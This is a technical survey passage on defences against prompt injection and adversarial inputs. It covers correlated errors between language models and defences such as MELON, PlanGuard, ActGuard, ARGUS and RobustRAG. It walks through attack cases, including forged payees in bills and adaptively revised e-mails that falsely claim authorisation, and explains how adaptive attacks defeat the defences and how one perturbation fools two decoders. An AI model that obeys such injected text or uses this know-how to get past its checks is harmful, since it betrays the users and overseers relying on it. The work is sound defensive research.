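An attacker may not need adversarial audio. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker who controls the input can replace it with a recording of the command. If a loudspeaker clearly plays "unlock the front door", every good recogniser will transcribe it correctly, so the decoders will agree. More accurate decoders make this attack more reliable. A second decoder on the same input can catch an altered signal that the decoders transcribe differently, but it can't tell who spoke.

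### Language models that give the same wrong answer

When the input is text, both decoders may be language models. These models have also revived interest in the original idea, N-version programming, by making code cheap to produce. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one program as a result. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

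Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

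These rates cover only questions that both models get wrong, so they don't measure the share of errors that would pass an agreement gate. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. If they miss questions independently of each other, both miss 4% of questions and the gate passes a wrong answer on 2.4%. If they miss exactly the same questions, it passes a wrong answer on 12%. The real figure is probably between these, because some questions are harder for both models.

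Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find what raises agreement between models on wrong answers. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with that information. Models of similar size also agreed more.

On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than developer on how often models made the same error. According to the regression, two average models from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Replacing a weak second decoder with a strong one will reduce the number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining ones are likely to match. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, since two good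 models that both give the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable as a reviewer of other models. When the researchers used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

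A September 2026 preprint suggests a way to find more independent pairs without access to their internals. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much a compression program gains by compressing two models' answers together:

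NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Here *C* is the compressed length, and *xy* is one answer followed by the other. If the answers share many patterns, the second adds little to the compressed length and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement after shuffling the bytes in each answer and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled text could explain. This leaves differences in how the models order their text.

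The researchers compared this distance with shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks, using a score on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant, so even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, greater distance went with fewer shared errors on all ten benchmarks, although the correlation was modest (−0.216 on average). Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors. The study is observational and did not test whether choosing distant models makes a combined system safer.

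*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Shared errors explain part of this gap, but weaker models in the vote may also have lowered its score. An agreement gate has an advantage over a vote because it can block the action when the decoders disagree.

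These language-model studies measured ordinary mistakes on exam-style questions, with no attacker involved, so they give little evidence of how often one hostile text would steer two models. If both models read an e-mail with a plain instruction to forward a file, both may understand it correctly and propose the same tool call. They would then agree because they read the same instruction, and the remedy is a provenance check or a second run that never reads the untrusted content.

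### Choosing the second decoder

The effect of using different training data is hard to isolate. Models from one company or with one base architecture probably share data too, and Kim and colleagues' regression does not separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared company or architecture. The older software experiments give an indirect reason to prefer different data. Bishop reports that the specification was the main source of common faults. In one reactor-protection experiment, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. For a trained decoder, the examples and their labels play much the same role as a specification. If both decoders learned from recordings in which "stop" was often mislabelled as "start", different architectures would not correct the error.

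There is more direct evidence on architecture, and the measured effect is small. The 7.6 points in Kim and colleagues' regression leave most agreement on wrong answers unexplained. In software, Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little effect on common faults. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest something similar for attacks that don't transfer. With one auxiliary recogniser, detection accuracy was 99.56% for the closely related DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and 98.92% for Google's quite different system. The auxiliary's accuracy on ordinary speech mattered more. Detection accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, which transcribed ordinary clips poorly. Two versions of DeepSpeech would probably be a worse choice than this comparison suggests against an attacker who targets both recognisers.

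Preprocessing the audio differently can limit what an attacker can hide. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a version of Kaldi on audio from which they had removed sounds that people can't hear and frequencies outside normal speech. An attacker who knew every detail of the system could still fool it, but the added noise became clearly audible, as a listening test with 355 people confirmed. The researchers found no successful attacks with very aggressive filtering, but ordinary recognition also got worse. They tested only one recogniser, so the result doesn't show that filtering reduces the errors that two decoders share. Filtering would help most when the user is close enough to hear that something is wrong.

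Adding a separate sensor addresses attacks that changing the software cannot. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that uses laser light to make a microphone register a spoken command. If two recognisers share that microphone, both receive the false command, however different they are. A second sensor that doesn't respond to laser light would not register the command. Zeng and colleagues gave every recogniser the same file, so their accuracy figures don't measure this benefit. Recognisers with separate sensors also no longer read the same input, which makes the arrangement closer to a confirmation gate.

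For ordinary errors, a builder can compare candidates for the second decoder on test commands. Suppose the first decoder gets 100 of 1,000 commands wrong. Candidate B gets 50 wrong, and 40 of those errors match the first decoder's. Candidate C gets 100 wrong, but only 20 match. If all their other errors fall on commands that the first decoder got right, B lets through 40 wrong commands and blocks 10 correct ones, while C lets through 20 wrong commands and blocks 80 correct ones. C may be the better choice for payments, even though B is more accurate, and B may be better for moving a cursor.

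## Comparing with a run that has not read the untrusted content

A second model may follow the instructions in the same hostile e-mail as the first, so a builder can change the input for the second run instead of the model. Running the agent again with either the user's request or the tool output removed, but not both, helps show which of the two led to the action.

If the second run reads only the user's request, a matching tool call is a reason to execute. A match is instead a reason to block if the second run reads only the tool outputs, because the agent would probably have made the same call whatever the user had asked for.

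| Defence | What the second run reads | What a matching tool call suggests |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | Tool outputs, without the user's request | The outputs contain a command that the agent is obeying |
| PlanGuard | The user's request and the tool list, without tool outputs | The user's request calls for this action |

### MELON: rerunning the agent without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request from the second run and keep the untrusted text. Before each tool call, the defence works as follows:

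1. The agent reads the request and everything its tools have returned, and proposes its next call.
2. MELON joins the tool outputs into one block and replaces the request with a neutral task. One version reads, "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
3. The same model answers this masked prompt. Ordinary content should lead to no tool calls, while content with an injected command should lead to the attacker's call.
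4. MELON adds any calls from the masked run to a cache that it keeps for the whole session.
5. It turns the agent's proposed call and each cached call into short descriptions and measures how similar they are in meaning. If any similarity score exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

The cache is needed because the two runs can reach the attacker's task at different times. The agent may finish some of the user's work first, while the masked run has no other work and starts on the injected command immediately.

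MELON raises an alarm only when the agent itself proposes a tool call that matches one from the masked run. Many injections fail to sway the agent, and raising an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool would interrupt the user's task for no benefit in those cases.

The test used four fixed wordings of the injection on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The table gives averages over the four wordings, with the undefended figure first in each cell.

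| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% → 0.24% | 69.08% → 58.78% | 80.41% → 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% → 0.95% | 46.50% → 36.29% | 57.73% → 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% → 1.27% | 54.65% → 46.30% | 74.88% → 63.92% |

Under the strongest attack wording against GPT-4o, MELON reduced task completion by more than it did on average. Attack success fell from 51.03% to 0.95%, but the share of users' tasks the agent completed also fell, from 54.05% to 32.91%. Some loss is inevitable because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack.

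Without any attack, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not detection errors. Blocking such actions may be sensible for some products, but the user asked for them, so the alarms still lower the clean acceptance rate. The alarms also don't account for the whole drop in completed tasks, since GPT-4o completed 12 fewer with MELON than without it.

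The comparison works only because it is limited to the agent's tool calls. Comparing complete outputs, including the accompanying text, raised attack success under the strongest wording from 0.95% to 17.33%. The two runs described the same malicious call in different words, so the comparison missed the match. Changing the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made almost no difference.

Comparing only tool calls also misses some attacks. Of 66 attacks that evaded detection across the three models, 48 reached their goal through the agent's reply to the user, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In another ten, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted and skipped a call that the masked run made, so the calls didn't match.

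The paper's full title describes MELON as provable, but the proof covers an extended version that averages the similarity scores from *n* different masking prompts. If attacks have an average score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of missing one is at most:

exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²), provided that μ is above θ

With 100 prompts, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018 for the same inputs.) The formula requires the scores to be independent, but one model reads the same text 100 times, so its errors are likely to be correlated. An attacker can also look for a text whose average score is below θ, which the bound doesn't cover. The proof, which Zhu and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is therefore weak support for the defence. The measurements in the table don't depend on it.

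### PlanGuard: planning from the request alone

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, an April 2026 preprint, withhold the attacker's text itself. A separate planner, also a language model, receives the user's request *I* and the list of available tools *T*. From these it writes a reference set of permitted actions:

*S* = *P*(*I*, *T*) = {*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*<sub>k</sub>}

Each action consists of a tool name and its arguments. The planner never receives web pages, e-mails or other tool output, so their content can't change the reference set. This protection is stronger than MELON's because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to hostile text.

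The agent then works normally, and PlanGuard checks every call it proposes. A call that exactly matches an entry in the set runs at once. If the tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call. If the tool is in the set but with different arguments, the call goes to a second stage, where a language model judges whether the difference is harmless. An exact comparison alone would reject a correct call if, for instance, the planner wrote a date as "last_week" and the agent wrote it as "lastweek".

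Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and the defence. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that the model's own safety training would not hide the effect of the defence. Attack success fell from 72.8% to 0%. Exact matching alone also reduced it to 0%, but the gate then raised false alarms in 27.00% of cases in one half of the benchmark and 38.01% in the other. The second stage cut these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

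The 0% probably reflects the blocking of unexpected tools more than the detection of altered arguments. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker tools, so most attacks require a tool that the user's request doesn't need, and the name rule blocks these without checking the arguments. If the attacker instead redirected a payment the user wanted, the defense would rely much more on the second stage. The preprint also reports false alarms rather than completed tasks. An agent can pass every check and still fail to do what the user asked, so these results don't show the full loss of usefulness.

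The second stage also weakens the isolation. Its language model, the judge, reads the user's request, the reference set, the agent's arguments, and the reasoning that the agent wrote before the call. The agent produced the arguments and reasoning after reading the untrusted content, so an attacker may be able to affect the judge indirectly, even though they cannot affect the planner.

### ActGuard: updating the reference at each step

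A plan written before the agent has read anything may be wrong for harmless reasons. For example, an agent that finds a shop out of stock may need a tool that nobody could have predicted from the request. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) replaces the fixed plan with a prediction of only the next step. Whenever the agent proposes a call, it also names one to three tools it might plausibly use next, and ActGuard compares the next call with that prediction.

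An unexpected tool doesn't lead to an immediate block. ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for the five passages most relevant to the call and estimates how much each one pushed the agent towards the unexpected tool. Let *f* be the tool that the agent chose, *g* the most likely tool from the prediction, *H* the request and history, and *s* one passage. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score is:

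Δ(*s*) = log [P(*f* | *H*) / P(*f* | *H* without *s*)] − log [P(*g* | *H*) / P(*g* | *H* without *s*)]

Suppose the model gives the unexpected tool a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.1 without it, and the expected tool 0.2 with the passage and 0.7 without it. The score is log(0.6/0.1) − log(0.2/0.7), or about 3.0, which suggests that the passage caused the change. Every passage with a score above zero goes to a verifier, another language model that checks whether the passage contains an injection. If the verifier finds one, ActGuard removes the passage and the agent retries the step.

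If the tool was expected, ActGuard instead looks for the passages that the tool's arguments came from and sends them to the verifier. This half of the check matters more for security. In one part of the benchmark, attack success was 3.0% with the complete system and 24.5% without the argument search.

The main benchmark was AgentDyn, with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases, in which the agent often has to change course because of what it reads. Again, the undefended figure comes first:

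| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% → 2.14% | 35.36% → 47.50% | 46.67% → 48.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% → 2.32% | 7.68% → 26.07% | 5.00% → 26.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% → 0.00% | 67.68% → 57.50% | 70.00% → 60.00% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced attack success from 33.93% to 0.42%, and completion under attack rose from 36.56% to 59.85%.

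ActGuard's prompt also gives the agent a strict response format and tells it to keep using tools until the task is complete. These instructions may explain the large gain for Gemini without any attack, since that model otherwise finished only 5% of the tasks. Blocking injections is unlikely to explain it. For DeepSeek, the strongest model in the test, ActGuard lowered ordinary completion by ten percentage points. The defence's benefit is therefore harder to separate from the prompt's than it appears from the GPT-4o-mini row.

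Wang and colleagues also compared one-step predictions with complete plans. With GPT-4o-mini, the one-step prediction covered the agent's choice in 65.89% of cases without an attack, while a complete plan matched in only 10.17%. Predicting one step is easier, so the gap doesn't measure security, but it does show that a gate that allowed only the original plan would block much legitimate work on these tasks. The one-step prediction also missed the agent's choice about a third of the time, so using it as a list of permitted tools would be too strict.

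ActGuard gains this flexibility but loses the isolation that PlanGuard's planner has. The agent makes each prediction from a history that includes untrusted outputs, so an attacker's text may influence both the call and the prediction it is checked against. If it does, the tool looks expected, and security depends on the argument search and the verifier.

### A bill whose payee is in the e-mail

Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay the bill in the email". The genuine bill is for $120, payable to the electricity company's account. An attacker could add a note asking the agent to send a second $120 to another account as a service charge. In a harder case, the attacker changes only the company's account number on the bill.

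PlanGuard's planner can infer that the agent should read an e-mail and make a payment, but it can't infer the payee or the amount. The arguments in the agent's payment call therefore won't match anything in the reference set, and the call goes to the second stage. The judge there can confirm that the user wanted to pay something, but it has no independent account number to compare. Approving the unchecked arguments would let a forged account through, while rejecting them would also block the genuine bill. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation and propose extracting the details with fixed rules as future work.

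MELON can raise a false alarm when a user asks the agent to pay a bill. A genuine bill may say "please pay $120 to this account", and a masked run told to execute instructions may propose that payment. The agent proposes it too, and the match raises an alarm. If the bill lists only an amount and an account number, the masked run may do nothing, and MELON then allows the payment. However, it would also allow a payment to a forged account listed in the same way.

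ActGuard traces the account number to the bill and sends the passage to its verifier. The verifier's instructions include a nearly identical example, in which it should accept an account number that a bill provides for payment but reject a demand for a separate transfer. ActGuard should therefore stop the added service charge if the verifier recognises it, but a forged number in an otherwise normal bill looks like ordinary payment information.

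*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) explains why a better prompt for the judge cannot solve the hardest version of this problem. If two situations give the agent exactly the same information, but the account is genuine in one and forged in the other, any rule must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It blocks the genuine payment with probability 1 − *p* and lets the attack through with probability *p*, so for such a pair the gate is no better than accepting commands at random.

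The argument applies only when nothing available to the agent distinguishes the two situations, so it doesn't rule out a solution. The agent could compare the account with last month's bill, check a digital signature or ask the user, and any of these might reveal the forgery. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to prove that an indistinguishable pair always exists, but they expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each verification method covers only some claims.

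### ARGUS and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) tested defences on tasks like the electricity bill. Its benchmark, AgentLure, has 40 tasks in which the user's request leaves out details that the agent must find. Each task appears with eight kinds of attack, making 320 cases. The attacker's text fits the surrounding material instead of using a generic command. Every test used GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

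Their own defence, ARGUS, decides passage by passage which text may justify an action. It keeps a graph of everything the agent reads and does, with links showing which text led to which call. A language model divides each new text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. In the bill example, the amount owed would be benign, while a service charge with no support elsewhere would be anomalous.

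When the agent proposes an action that changes something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of these are anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages would be enough on their own. It also checks the action against limits taken from the user's request before the agent read anything else. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the call and gives the agent a hint about what to verify before trying again. Unlike PlanGuard's planner, ARGUS can use the account number in the bill while leaving out the passage containing the request for a second payment.

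| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | – |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 35.0% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 12.5% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% |

This comparison doesn't include PlanGuard, but ACE and DRIFT also plan from the user's request. ToolFilter uses the request to choose which tools the agent may call. ACE, DRIFT and ToolFilter all let through more attacks than MELON or ARGUS, which is consistent with the example of the bill. Once payment is permitted, the main question is whom to pay, and the request doesn't contain the answer.

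MELON had the lowest attack success, but it blocked at least one action in 14 of the 40 ordinary tasks. It still did much better than random blocking. A random gate that caused the same drop in ordinary completion, from 92.5% to 65.0%, would leave attack success at about 20%, compared with MELON's 1.6%. Even so, users may not find this protection worth losing more than a quarter of ordinary tasks, and under attack the agent finished only about one task in nine.

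ARGUS had the best balance, but under attack the agent finished no more tasks with it than without a defence. An attacker who can't redirect a payment may still prevent it. With only 40 tasks, each one changes the ordinary completion rate by 2.5 percentage points. Weng and colleagues built both the benchmark and the defence, so these figures need an independent test.

Most of ARGUS's protection comes from the model that labels the passages. When the researchers treated every text as one benign passage, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the undefended rate. The labelling model has to read the hostile text to label it, so ARGUS lacks the isolation that kept such text from influencing PlanGuard's planner.

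ARGUS also can't detect a complete forgery. In one test, a forged invoice made the attacker's account the only account in the record. The agent's payment followed from that invoice and stayed within the user's request, so ARGUS approved it. Weng and colleagues conclude that detecting such forgeries requires evidence about the document itself, such as a signature or a check with the issuer.

### Voting over isolated sources

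If several independent documents contain the answer, the system can keep a forged one from affecting how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from passages found by a search system. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so an instruction in one hostile passage can lead it to ignore the rest. The paper's system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers.

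The guarantee depends on how many answers the attacker can change. Suppose ten passages each go into a separate prompt, and seven of the ten answers to "What is the highest mountain?" are "Everest". An attacker who replaces one passage can change at most one answer, so Everest keeps at least six votes and any other mountain gets at most four. This holds whatever the replaced passage contains, because the model never reads it while answering from the other nine.

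RobustRAG needs more than a simple vote because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version counts keywords across the separate answers, with each answer adding at most one to a keyword's count. It then gives the model the common keywords, but not the passages, and asks for a final answer. Another version combines the model's next-word probabilities from each group of passages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much one group can change the total.

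Sharing one model among all the groups doesn't break this guarantee. Correlated errors can still make the answer wrong, but Xiang and colleagues certify a question only after checking that the answer stays correct under every change an attacker could make to a limited number of passages. The main tests assume one hostile passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% of answers were certified. Ordinary retrieval scored 69%, with none certified. The 38% is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, since an answer without a certificate may still be correct under a real attack. The success rate of known attacks fell from over 90% to about 10% in tests.

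The method requires useful honest passages to outnumber hostile ones. A web search may meet this requirement if the attacker controls only one or two of the top results. The bill in the user's inbox doesn't, because there is only one copy and nine unrelated e-mails don't contain the account number. Xiang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and text generation, not tool calls. An agent could use voting to establish a fact before it acts, for example by checking the company's account number separately in the new bill, in an old bill and on the company's website. But a majority for the account number wouldn't show that the user wanted to pay.

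### Results against attackers who know the defence

Most of the low attack rates above come from tests with fixed attack texts that were not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including MELON, using attacks adapted to each one and a large amount of computation. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues found none of the 12 robust, but the 90% figure describes most of the group and is not a specific result for MELON.

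On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and another prompting defence, both simpler than MELON, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors like those Shaw found. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much like an addition that Zhu and colleagues tried with MELON. MELON's 0.24% on the same benchmark covers only four fixed wordings, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed, especially one who can make repeated attempts.

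Later defences have faced milder tests. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker who knows PlanGuard would struggle to mislead its second stage, but they report no attack designed to do so. ActGuard's developers tried one attack on its search for relevant passages and one on its verifier, and neither made attacks succeed more often. The agent did complete fewer tasks under the attack on the search, because extra checks and retries used up its permitted attempts.

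ARGUS faced a more demanding test, in which the benchmark's builders received its full design and a record of how it had handled each attack, then rewrote the attacks. The attacks' success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, or from about 12 to 19 of the 320 cases. Most of the rise came from messages that one agent passes to another, where the rate went from 2.5% to 15.0%. The result is encouraging, but the researchers evaluated each rewritten attack only once, without revising it further. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that improve over many rounds of feedback, which is a much harder test.

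Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether repeatedly revising malicious e-mails made them more effective against an e-mail assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant to read messages but not send them. Fixed e-mails that falsely claimed authorisation made it send a message in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, and revised ones did so in 96.7%. The same revised e-mails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The assistant had no separate gate, so these figures don't measure MELON, PlanGuard or ARGUS. They do suggest that a second language model would judge the truth of such claims poorly if its only evidence were the same e-mail.

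## Measuring how often an attack wins over both decoders

Adaptive attacks have defeated many text defences. The counterpart for agreement gates is the shared-input attack, which targets both decoders at once. Tai gives a short formula that separates the three quantities determining how often this attack leads to an unauthorised action.

### Three factors in one rate

Take only the cases in which the user's command differs from the one the attacker wants. Let *A* be the event that the first decoder outputs the attacker's command, and *B* the event that the second decoder does. The execution probability *e* is the chance that the system then runs the command without further confirmation. The attack succeeds only if all three things happen, so:

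residual success rate = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × *e*

The product of the first two factors is the joint hit rate, the share of attacks in which both decoders output the attacker's command. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks. The first decoder outputs the attacker's command in 600 of them, and the second decoder does the same in 450 of those 600. If the system immediately executes two thirds of those 450 commands and sends the rest for confirmation, 300 attacks succeed without confirmation, a rate of 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.667 ≈ 0.3. Any attack that gets through the confirmation step adds to this total.

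With the first decoder alone and no confirmation, 600 attacks would have succeeded. The gate multiplies that number by P(*B* given *A*) × *e*, which is 0.5 here. To cut successful attacks tenfold, from 600 to 60, a builder has to bring this product down to 0.1. A plain agreement gate executes everything the decoders agree on, so *e* is 1 and the builder has to bring P(*B* given *A*) itself down to 0.1.

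A tester can estimate P(*B* given *A*) only from attacks that fooled the first decoder, and there may be few of these. Suppose ten of 200 attacks fool the first decoder and the second decoder resists all ten. The second decoder's measured failure rate on such attacks is then zero, but with only ten cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is 26%.

### What separate tests leave open

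It is tempting to test each decoder separately and multiply the results. If an attack fools each decoder 40% of the time, independence gives a joint hit rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The same two rates are compatible with very different gates:

| Which attacks fool the second decoder | P(*B* given *A*) | Joint hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of those that fool the first | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of those that fool the first | 0.4 | 0.16 |
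| Exactly those that fool the first | 1 | 0.4 |

In general, the joint hit rate must lie between these limits:

max(0, P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1) ≤ P(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(P(*A*), P(*B*))

The lower limit matters when both decoders are weak. If 90 of 100 attacks fool the first decoder and 90 fool the second, at least 80 must fool both. The upper limit is the attack's success rate against the harder decoder, since any attack that fools both must fool that one. One very robust decoder is therefore enough to keep the joint rate low, even if the other is weak.

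Both limits assume that the tester gave the two decoders the same altered inputs. Testers often attack each decoder with disturbances tuned to it alone. Two rates of 90% from such tests don't imply that any single disturbance fools both decoders, so the lower limit no longer applies. An attacker might also accept a lower success rate on the first decoder to find a disturbance that works on both, which neither test would measure.

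Agreement on clean inputs doesn't determine the joint hit rate either, because it describes the decoders' outputs when nobody has changed the signal, whereas *A* and *B* describe their outputs afterwards. Two pairs of decoders could each agree on 95% of ordinary commands, yet one pair could have a joint hit rate of 0 and the other 0.4. Clean tests do reveal natural errors that two decoders share, but an attacker can look for inputs that never occur naturally.

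### How one small change moves both decoders

A decoder scores each possible command and outputs the highest-scoring one. Its margin against the attacker's command is the best score among the other commands minus the score of the attacker's command. If the margin is positive, the attack fails on that decoder. To win over both decoders, the attacker needs a change to the input that makes both margins negative.

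Let *m*<sub>g</sub> be the margin of decoder *g* on the original input. The attacker chooses a pattern *u* that says how hard to push each number in the recording, and in which direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one number. A single pattern is certain to fool both decoders if, for each of them:

ε × (−∇*m*<sub>g</sub> · *u*) > *m*<sub>g</sub> + ρ<sub>g</sub>

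The gradient ∇*m*<sub>g</sub> lists how strongly the margin responds to each number in the recording. The left side is therefore the estimated fall in the margin, assuming that the response stays constant as the change grows. Since the response varies, ρ<sub>g</sub> allows for the largest possible error in that estimate. One change fools both decoders if, for each decoder, the estimated fall exceeds the margin's starting value plus ρ<sub>g</sub>.

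The left side can be large even when ε is tiny because many small changes add up. Tai's decoders take 8,192 numbers as input. Suppose a decoder's margin changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one number, and ε, the most each number can change, is 0.08. Changing every number by 0.08 in the direction that lowers one decoder's margin reduces that margin by 8,192 × 0.01 × 0.08, or about 6.6.

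Suppose the second decoder is equally sensitive, but the best directions for the two decoders are unrelated. The two directions will still match on about half the numbers by chance. An attacker who pushes only those numbers lowers both margins by about 3.3. If each margin starts at 2 and the allowance for error is 1, a drop of 3.3 is enough to fool both decoders.

A third unrelated decoder wouldn't help in this example. If the attacker pushes each number in the direction that suits at least two of the three, the push suits any given decoder three quarters of the time and works against it one quarter of the time, so the net effect is again half the maximum, or 3.3. The attacker struggles only when two decoders respond in nearly opposite ways to the same changes, which is unlikely if both have learned to recognise the same command.

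The inequality is sufficient for an attack to succeed, but not necessary. Whether a particular pair of decoders satisfies it has to be measured.

### The attack on two EEG decoders

Tai's attack searches for such a change in 40 steps. At each step, the software calculates how to move both decoders towards the target command, changes each number by up to 0.005, and trims the total change to fit the budget. The largest budget was 0.08 standard deviations of the training signal, or about 4% of the amplitude that the signal exceeds only 5% of the time.

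The decoders in the main left/right test were right on only about 78% of clean events and often disagreed. Under attack, both output the attacker's direction in every case, so P(*A*), P(*B* given *A*) and *e* were all 1, and the agreement gate had no effect. In every training run of a related test, a search found directions that would lower both margins at once.

Decoders this inaccurate might be easy to fool because many of their correct outputs have low confidence. Tai therefore repeated the attack on selected cases from an earlier part of the same data. Before the attack, both decoders had output the correct command in every one of these cases, with an average confidence of 96%. The attack fooled both decoders in all 800 cases.

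The reported 95% confidence interval for that result, 99.5% to 100%, is probably too narrow. The 800 cases come from ten training runs of 80 cases each, drawn from a test set of 300 events, so many are likely to be the same events read by newly trained copies of the same two networks. Still, no run contained a failure, and the result rules out the explanation that the attack works only on commands the decoders already found doubtful.

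Smaller budgets give a more informative picture, because the attack sometimes fails:

| Budget | First decoder outputs the target | Second decoder agrees, given that the first does | Estimated joint hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.805 | 0.893 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 0.04 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.88–0.92 |
| 0.08 | 0.999 | 1.000 | about 1 |

The last column is a range because the two measured rates have different denominators. The first rate covers 120 cases per run, including 60 in which the user wanted the target command. The second covers only the cases in which the user wanted something else. At the smallest budget, if the first decoder produced the target in all 60 cases in which the user wanted it, its hit rate on the others would be 0.61 and the joint rate would be 0.54. If it had the same hit rate in both groups, the joint rate would be 0.72.

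At the smallest attack budget, the second decoder blocked only about one in nine of the attacks that fooled the first. Weaker attacks beat both decoders less often mainly because fewer of them fooled the first. The same pattern appeared with people whose recordings were not in the training data. The two networks are from the same family and were trained on the same data, so a less similar pair might do better.

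### Hardened decoders and the commands they block

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a decoder more robust. The developer attacks the decoder during training and teaches it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Tai kept the ordinary first decoder and adversarially trained the second. Tai also tried an ensemble, a gate that combines several adversarially trained decoders. In two of the versions, the gate executed a command only if the decoders' confidence exceeded a threshold.

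These gates let through fewer attacks, but they also blocked many ordinary commands. This lowers clean coverage, which here is the share of all clean test cases in which the system executed the target command. With two equally common commands, clean coverage can't go much above half. The last column gives the attack success of the random gate introduced earlier, set to match each row's coverage.

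| Gate | Clean coverage | Attack success | Random gate with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decoder alone | 0.499 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hardened pair | 0.400 | 0.853 | 0.80 |
| Hardened pair with thresholds | 0.218 | 0.693 | 0.44 |
| Hardened ensemble with thresholds | 0.204 | 0.590 | 0.41 |

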